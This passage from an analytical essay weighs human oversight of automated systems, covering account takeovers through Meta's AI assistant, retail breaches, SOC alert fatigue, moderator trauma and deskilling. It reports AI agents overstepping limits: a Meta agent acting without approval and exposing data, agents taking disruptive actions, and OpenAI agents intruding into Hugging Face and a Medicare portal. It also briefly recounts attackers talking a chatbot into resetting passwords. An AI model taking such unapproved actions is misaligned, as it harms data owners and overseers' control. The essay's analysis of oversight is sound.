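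An employee who watched the totals might have been more useful than one who approved each reset. If all 20,225 takeovers were real, there were about 460 a day on average, although many may have come near the end as the instructions spread. Meta could have counted the reset links sent to addresses the account had never used. The system was supposed to reject such addresses, so the count should have been zero, and an engineer would have needed no special judgement to see that 460 was wrong. But someone had to think of counting them. This is a stronger reason to pay for tuning and operation than to have a person approve every password reset.

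Victims said that after the thefts, too, they had no way to take their problem to a human, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that she got her account back in only 5 to 10 minutes. Her experience may not be typical, but it suggests that the delay other victims faced was not technically necessary.

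### Marks & Spencer, where attackers deceived people

Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, suffered an intrusion in April 2025 that began with people rather than a chatbot. In July, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had got in through "sophisticated impersonation" and that a third party was involved. They posed as a particular person whose details they knew, rather than just asking for a new password.

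M&S stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and estimated that the attack would reduce its operating profit by about £300 million, before insurance and cost savings. It has not published the conversation in which the deception took place, so outsiders can't tell whether someone skipped an identity check or carried out a weak one correctly. Tata Consultancy Services, which provided IT support to M&S, said the attackers had not compromised any of its own systems or users.

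Having a person in the process did not protect M&S. In response to that spring's attacks on retailers, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised companies to review how their help desks confirm someone's identity before resetting a password, particularly for staff with special privileges. Meta promised nearly the same remedy a year later, saying it would repair the check on email addresses before bringing its tool back. In both cases, the quality of the check probably mattered more than whether a person or software carried it out.

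The Instagram attack was easier to repeat than the one on M&S. An impostor who phones a help desk has to persuade someone each time, and may eventually reach an employee who gets suspicious and warns the others. The Instagram attackers could send the same sentence to the same assistant for weeks. Mims warned of this danger in 2017. Even so, a single successful intrusion cost M&S hundreds of millions of pounds, because of what the attackers could reach once they were inside.

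### Project OT

In August 2026, Reuters reported on a plan at Meta called Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises the investigation, which drew on internal documents and more than 20 people with knowledge of the company. Under the plan, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of staff would move from doing the work to supervising the agents, a role known as being on the loop.

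Meta confirmed the project and said the most drastic scenarios, which would have cut teams by up to 60%, applied only to certain teams. On 20 May it cut about 8,000 jobs (roughly 10% of its staff), and that week it moved another 7,000 people into AI roles. The night before the layoffs, Mark Zuckerberg had called off planning for a second round in November.

Internal posts compared several measures with the year before:

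| Measure | Increase |
|---|---:|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | 220% |
| New or upgraded features that reached users | 36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | 40% |
| Staff time spent resolving these incidents | 70% |

Meta declined to comment on these numbers. Having fewer people is only one possible explanation for them.

One possible explanation is that Meta was changing more code. Incidents rose by 40% while code changes more than tripled, so if the measures cover the same period and systems, incidents per code change fell by more than half. The total could therefore have risen even if the average change had become safer. Users would have gained little from this, because new features rose by only 36%, so incidents per new feature stayed about the same.

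Lack of oversight is another possible cause. TechSpot reports that an internal post in April blamed AI agents without sufficient oversight for "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". If people had reviewed every code change, they would have had 3.2 times as much to read after the increase, or about 4.6 times as much per reviewer in a team that had lost 30% of its members. They would probably have started approving changes without reading them carefully, so review would have helped only if Meta had also limited how much code the agents could submit.

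The layoffs can't explain the earliest problems. Infrastructure teams reported warning signs in March, and the post about disruptive agents followed in April, before the layoffs on 20 May. Having fewer staff could have made later incidents worse. TechSpot reports that some engineering units had shrunk by as much as 30% by the end of May, through transfers as well as layoffs.

In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely gives a plausible account of how this could do damage. Infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to AI training work, in addition to the layoffs, and some of those who left knew the systems best. He also argues that a team needs at least six engineers to take turns answering alerts properly, but Meta wanted teams of three to five.

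This would help explain why time spent on incidents grew faster than the number of incidents. Based on these figures, the average incident took about 21% more staff time than a year earlier. But the incidents may also have become more serious, the agents' code may have been harder to understand, or Meta may have changed what it counts as a major incident. Separating these explanations would require monthly figures for each team, including teams that lost nobody.

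Gergely lists the Instagram takeovers as a result of the layoffs and transfers. This is doubtful because the takeovers began 33 days before the layoffs, and hackers were reportedly discussing the weakness even earlier. Meta's hurry to automate may well have contributed to both the layoffs and the faulty check, but that would not mean that one caused the other.

### Alerts that people dismissed at Target

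In 2013, software at the American retailer Target detected an attack, but people did not act on the warning. Thieves had entered the company's network using login details they stole from a refrigeration contractor, and installed programs that copied customers' card numbers at the tills. Bloomberg Businessweek and the staff of a US Senate committee both reconstructed the breach in March 2014.

FireEye's security product raised an alert about the malware on 30 November and more alerts on 2 December. Target's monitoring team in Bangalore passed a warning to the security operations center in Minneapolis, which did not follow it up. The Justice Department contacted Target on 12 December, and Target removed the malware three days later. By then the thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

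FireEye's product could delete malicious software automatically, but according to Bloomberg Businessweek, Target's security team had turned that function off. Deletion, the one step that might have stopped the theft, therefore depended on a person. In this case, having a person in the loop may have allowed the theft to succeed, but we can't be sure, because the thieves might have replaced a deleted program with another.

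Leaving the automatic response off may have been reasonable. Target said that it logged a vast number of events every week and that its team had reviewed the thieves' activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. The first alert also came on the Saturday after Thanksgiving, one of the busiest shopping weekends of the year, when wrongly disabling a payment system would have been very expensive. The mistake was to leave the decision to people without making sure that someone investigated before the thieves had finished. Sending dismissed alerts about the card system to a second analyst would have given the SOC another chance to catch the theft.

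### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, identified a student's empty crisp packet as a gun. Omnilert, the company that supplied the system, told the BBC that its reviewers had looked at the image and passed the alert to the school district's safety team. The safety team saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert.

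The school's principal did not realise that the team had cancelled the alert. She contacted the police officer assigned to the school, who called for help. Police arrived with guns drawn, made Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, kneel, and handcuffed him. They searched him and found no weapon.

At least two sets of people checked the image. One made the same mistake as the software, and the other corrected it, but the correction did not reach the principal in time to make a difference. The school district could have prevented the harm by alerting the principal only after its safety team had confirmed the threat, or by making sure that a cancellation reached everyone who had received the alert. Neither change needs an additional reviewer. The first would delay the alert in a real shooting, which may be why the district notified several people at once.

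Omnilert said that its system had worked as designed, and the district's superintendent similarly said that the program had raised an alert so that people could look at it. This describes the software accurately but is a poor defence of the whole arrangement, because a design that includes human review should be judged by what happens after the review.

A correction is more reliable when it takes effect directly. Meta wrongly suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement in October 2026 and said that an automated review restored it about an hour later. IBTimes UK's *Meta Blames Claude AI for No Kings Instagram Ban* adds that organisers waited hours for full control of the account.

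### An employee who followed an agent's advice

People can also carry out a machine's mistake themselves. Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, describes an incident at Meta in March 2026. An engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent acted without approval, which exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who had no right to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data.

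ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* shows that the exposure happened because a person trusted what the agent had written, which calling the agent "rogue" leaves out. The agent acted without approval, but there was still a person between its advice and the data. This could be an example of automation bias, or the employee may have had no practical way to tell that the advice was wrong. In either case, limits on what the employee's account could change might have prevented the exposure.

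### How long it took to find out

A person on the loop can intervene only after learning that something is wrong, which can take days. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

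The second incident took longer to discover. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least 44 days later, which is as long as Meta took to discover the Instagram takeovers.

These delays are not fully comparable, because Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI knew who was behind it. But in each case, the people best able to stop the system found out too late to do so. An operator who can stop a system is of little use during a three-day attack if the company needs nine days to connect the attack with that system.

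### Failures without a denominator

We can't tell from these cases how often such failures happen. Meta's notice gives the number of suspected takeovers but not the number of people the assistant helped. About 0.2% of the assistant's resets went to thieves if it also reset 10 million passwords for genuine owners in those 44 days, but about 9% did if it reset only 200,000. To compare it with a human help desk, we would also need the help desk's rate, which can't be calculated from the single incident at M&S.

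The cases are also a biased sample, because we mostly hear about harm that nobody prevented. State laws required Meta to report the stolen accounts, but no law requires a company to report that a help-desk worker refused to reset a password for a suspicious caller. The worker may never learn whether the caller was a thief. If Kenwood's principal had known about the cancellation, human reviewers would have protected Taki Allen from the software's mistake, and hardly anyone outside the school would have heard of it. Software's successes also go unreported, including every Instagram account that two-factor authentication protected.

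A company can measure some of this itself by hiring testers to pose as account thieves, sending them to both the chatbot and the help desk without warning either team, and counting how often each gives an account away. It should also send testers who have in fact lost their email and password, because a help desk that turned everyone away would get a perfect score on the first test.

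## What reviewers and analysts report, and what happens to their skills

Incident reports contain little about an ordinary shift, when an analyst closes one harmless alert after another. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners about this work and interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. The sample is small, and it is not random because they recruited through their own contacts with senior managers.

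The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's impression, not a count. The analyst said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives but that someone still had to look at them. In the survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Their estimates varied widely. One said that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

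### Correct alarms about harmless events

Analysts used "false positive" to mean either a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security has happened, or a "benign trigger", where the rule has found what it was written to find but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, one rule detects outdated versions of Java that an attacker could exploit. It is usually right, but many companies knowingly run old versions, so it raises many alarms that nobody will act on.

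Some cases fall in between. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The rule worked as written, but a better one would have checked the context.

An incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that most alarms were benign triggers, and they conclude that benign triggers make up most of the 99%. That is plausible, but again nobody counted the benign triggers.

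Both kinds lower precision, but they need different remedies. A vendor can fix a badly written rule for all its customers at once. Recognising a benign trigger takes knowledge of the organisation, as with the university's tunnel alerts, so buying a more accurate detector may leave a company's analysts as busy as before.

People also add false positives. Five of the seven SOCs monitored other organisations' networks for a fee, and interviewees said that analysts there reviewed doubtful alarms but passed them on, mainly because they feared looking incompetent or incurring a fine.

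### How many alerts nobody investigates

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention caused by handling too many alerts, most of them false. Surveys provide plenty of evidence about the number of alerts but very little about attention.

The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reports that 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. The share who encountered them "very frequently" rose from 13% to 20%. Part of the increase may come from differences in who answered, since the 2025 survey had only about 300 respondents.

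The SANS Institute's web page (2026) about the paper *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* states that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The page attributes both figures to the institute's 2025 SOC survey, but neither appears in the survey's report, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), or in the 2026 edition. The paper's abstract (Fuchs, 2026) attributes only the two-thirds figure to the survey. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, which uses the company's product to illustrate its argument for AI. Neither figure should count as a SANS finding until someone produces the underlying data.

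Other surveys give very different figures for the share of alerts that go uninvestigated. A Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security professionals found 63%, according to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports 28%, from a survey Prophet Security commissioned of 250 people. Vectra AI and Prophet Security both sell AI to security teams, and their surveys relied on respondents' answers instead of logs.

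The Prophet Security figures are also hard to reconcile. Respondents estimated that the average investigation took 75 minutes, and over a quarter of their organisations received more than 500 alerts a day. At that speed, a SOC would need 56 analysts working eight-hour shifts to investigate 72% of 500 daily alerts. The most common team size in the 2025 SANS survey was about ten. Large companies have larger teams, but respondents were probably thinking of serious cases when they estimated the time and of quick checks when they estimated the share of alerts investigated.

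In the same survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. A respondent whose company ignored 50,000 alerts and suffered one such incident would count towards the 60%, so the figure doesn't measure the share of ignored alerts that were attacks.

### Analysts' opinions of AI

In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning at work, but only 36% used it as a defined part of their SOC's procedures. Most of the other users did so on their own initiative. Crowley's main worry is that analysts will accept confident, well-written output that they don't have the expertise to challenge. The survey did not test whether this happens, but Microsoft's phishing trial found that wrong "harmless" verdicts misled analysts.

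The survey also found that 59% of 69 security executives said management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. An executive's assurance that skilled people will check the AI's output is therefore worth confirming with the people who would do the checking.

Vendors' surveys of analysts need more caution. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* claims that 94% viewed AI more positively after using the company's agent. The figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance trial, which Dropzone AI says it commissioned. The title is misleading because the 148 analysts include the control group. The company doesn't say how many people answered the question, but its percentages (94%, 88%, 82%, 12% and 6%) would all fit a group of just 17.

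One measure in the trial comes closer to fatigue. The completeness of analysts' work fell between the first investigation and the second, by 29% without the agent and by 16% with it. The second investigation may have been harder, so fatigue may not explain the whole 29% drop. The difference between the groups is better evidence that the agent helped, but two investigations are much less tiring than months of night shifts.

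In the Alahmadi survey, 18 of 20 analysts agreed that detection needs a human in the loop, but they have an interest in saying so because detection is their job. Their complaints about tedious alarms are more convincing, because those complaints also support automating part of their work.

### Harm to moderators

Part of the burden on moderators is the material they have to watch. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok for three years, lists pornography, terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

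Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024). More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content more often reported more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which can develop from witnessing harm to others. This pattern is consistent with the content causing the harm, but a survey at one point in time can't prove it. The survey may also have missed the worst cases if moderators who became ill had left the job. It may overstate the problem if distressed moderators were more likely to take part.

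The most serious clinical findings come from Kenya, where 185 former Facebook moderators were suing Meta and the contractor Samasource. A psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, assessed the 144 who volunteered and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, which he rated severe in 81% of them. A clinical assessment is stronger evidence of illness than a questionnaire, but these volunteers were seeking compensation, and their lawyers submitted the results to the court. The 81% can't be applied to moderators in general, but it does show that well over a hundred people who had done this work for one contractor were seriously ill.

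The harm also costs companies money. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing.

Targets can make the work worse. A TikTok moderator told Wootton-Cane that the company had once expected her to watch 1,200 videos a day, which is 24 seconds per video over an eight-hour shift without breaks. Moderators said software penalises them if they don't move the mouse or touch the screen within a fixed time, whatever the video shows, and that the resulting grades determine their bonuses. Some colleagues had stopped taking breaks, and one moderator had seen a neurologist about headaches.

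If these accounts are accurate, the targets also undermine the case for human review. A reviewer who pauses to work out whether a teenager is joking about suicide appears idle in the software. Reviewers working under these conditions will make avoidable mistakes, and the company may then compare its AI's accuracy with theirs.

### What AI can spare them

TikTok's strongest reply is that technology cut moderators' exposure to graphic content by 76% in a year. Given the evidence that such content harms them, even half that reduction would be a strong reason to remove people from some kinds of review.

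How much each moderator benefited depends on what TikTok counted. If 100 moderators each saw 50 graphic videos a day and the company kept only 24 moderators, total exposure would fall by 76%, but those who stayed would still see 50 each. Exposure could also appear to fall if TikTok moved the work to contractors abroad and didn't count them. TikTok could settle this by publishing the average number of graphic videos per moderator, including contractors.

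Automation has not ended moderators' exposure to harmful content. According to Elton, TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. The remaining 3% would be about 5.6 million videos, and moderators also watch videos they decide to leave up.

Two of the moderators who criticise TikTok's AI are in a legal dispute with the company over its job cuts, while TikTok has its own interest in presenting the cuts as protection for moderators. Moderators also see many of the AI's mistakes because the doubtful videos are sent to them, so the one who said it makes mistakes "all the time" may be overestimating its overall error rate. But both sides agree that the content does harm, and the moderators' testimony on this point is especially credible because it doesn't help them argue for keeping their jobs.

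In the deferral rule, harm to the reviewer belongs in r, the cost of a review. Software should therefore take more of the cases that are both graphic and clear, such as new copies of a video that someone has already identified as child abuse, because a person who watches it again adds almost nothing. A moderator told Wootton-Cane that 90% of what she sees comes from children, many of them clearly under 13, and that most of these videos had been flagged for references to suicide. These cases are also distressing, but they are harder to hand over to software because they depend on judgement, and a mistake in either direction could hurt a child.

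Better tools can reduce the harm from the reviews people still have to do. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) tested changes to the display with working reviewers at Google. They found that showing images in greyscale reduced the emotional impact, while blurring them completely made the job difficult. A company that has people check a random sample of the AI's removals could use greyscale and divide the sample among many reviewers.

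### Go players improved

Bainbridge expected people to lose skills they no longer practise. Professional Go players are a useful test, because they have had access to superhuman programs for years.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals over 71 years. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move, and treated a smaller gap as a better decision. The analysis required 58 billion simulated game patterns.

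Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often chose moves that did not appear in earlier records, and these new moves were better than the new moves of earlier years. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional ideas and explore.

The study compares players before and after they had access to AI, with no control group that lacked it, so other changes in training could have contributed. It also uses a program to judge moves, which favours anyone who memorises a program's moves. KataGo's ring weakness shows that such programs have blind spots. Still, the program is far stronger than any human, and it would be surprising if players had improved this much by its standard without getting better at the game.

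### Endoscopists found fewer growths

Doctors may have had the opposite experience. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system to help detect growths, at the end of 2021. In the second period, the date of the examination determined whether the endoscopist used AI.

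| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

In the main comparison, between the first two rows, the detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained lower after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work without help.

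The result is worrying but doesn't establish that AI caused a loss of skill. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. The rate with AI was also lower than the rate before AI arrived, so either the system didn't make up for the lost skill or something else about the patients or the work had changed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, but it may be long enough to develop a habit of waiting for the software to point things out.

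### Why both results can be true

Go players mostly use AI to study. They can choose a move, see which one the program recommends and work out why, but they have to play tournaments without it. Endoscopists used AI during examinations, where it did part of the searching by marking possible growths on the screen. On days without AI, nobody told them what they had missed.

This explanation also fits Berger and colleagues' finding that people in experiments on human-AI teams rarely had a chance to learn. But it is based on comparing two professions that differ in many other ways. Go players have hours to think and a strong incentive to improve, while endoscopists have to notice something small on a moving image.

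The Polish study also casts doubt on whether doing some work without AI is enough to preserve skill. Endoscopists did 47% of their examinations in the second period without AI, and detection still fell, though a loss of skill may not have been the cause. People may need to find out afterwards what they missed, as Go players can.

### No direct evidence on analysts or moderators

No published study appears to have followed security analysts or content moderators for long enough to show whether routine use of AI makes them better or worse at their work when they do it without AI. The closest evidence is DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, in which raters improved over several rounds, but they were doing a different job for a fairly short time.

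A small study suggests that analysts' skill is hard to judge from their verdicts alone. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees real alarms from their own SOC. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. They may have had sound intuitions that they couldn't put into words. But where most alarms are false, someone can be right most of the time by habitually calling them harmless. That person would be no help against an unusual attack.

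A company might protect its analysts' skills by having them judge an alert before they see the agent's verdict, then compare the two and later learn the right answer. This is closer to how a Go player reviews a game, whereas reading the agent's verdict before the logs puts analysts in much the same position as the endoscopists. Judging first takes longer, so a SOC might use this method on only some alerts.

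The company would also have to test people without the AI, before and after they start using it. It would need about 290 judgements of real or planted attacks in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%. Few SOCs see that many real attacks, so most would have to plant them. A large platform has enough harmful posts for such a test, and it could choose ones that aren't graphic so that the test doesn't expose moderators to more violence.
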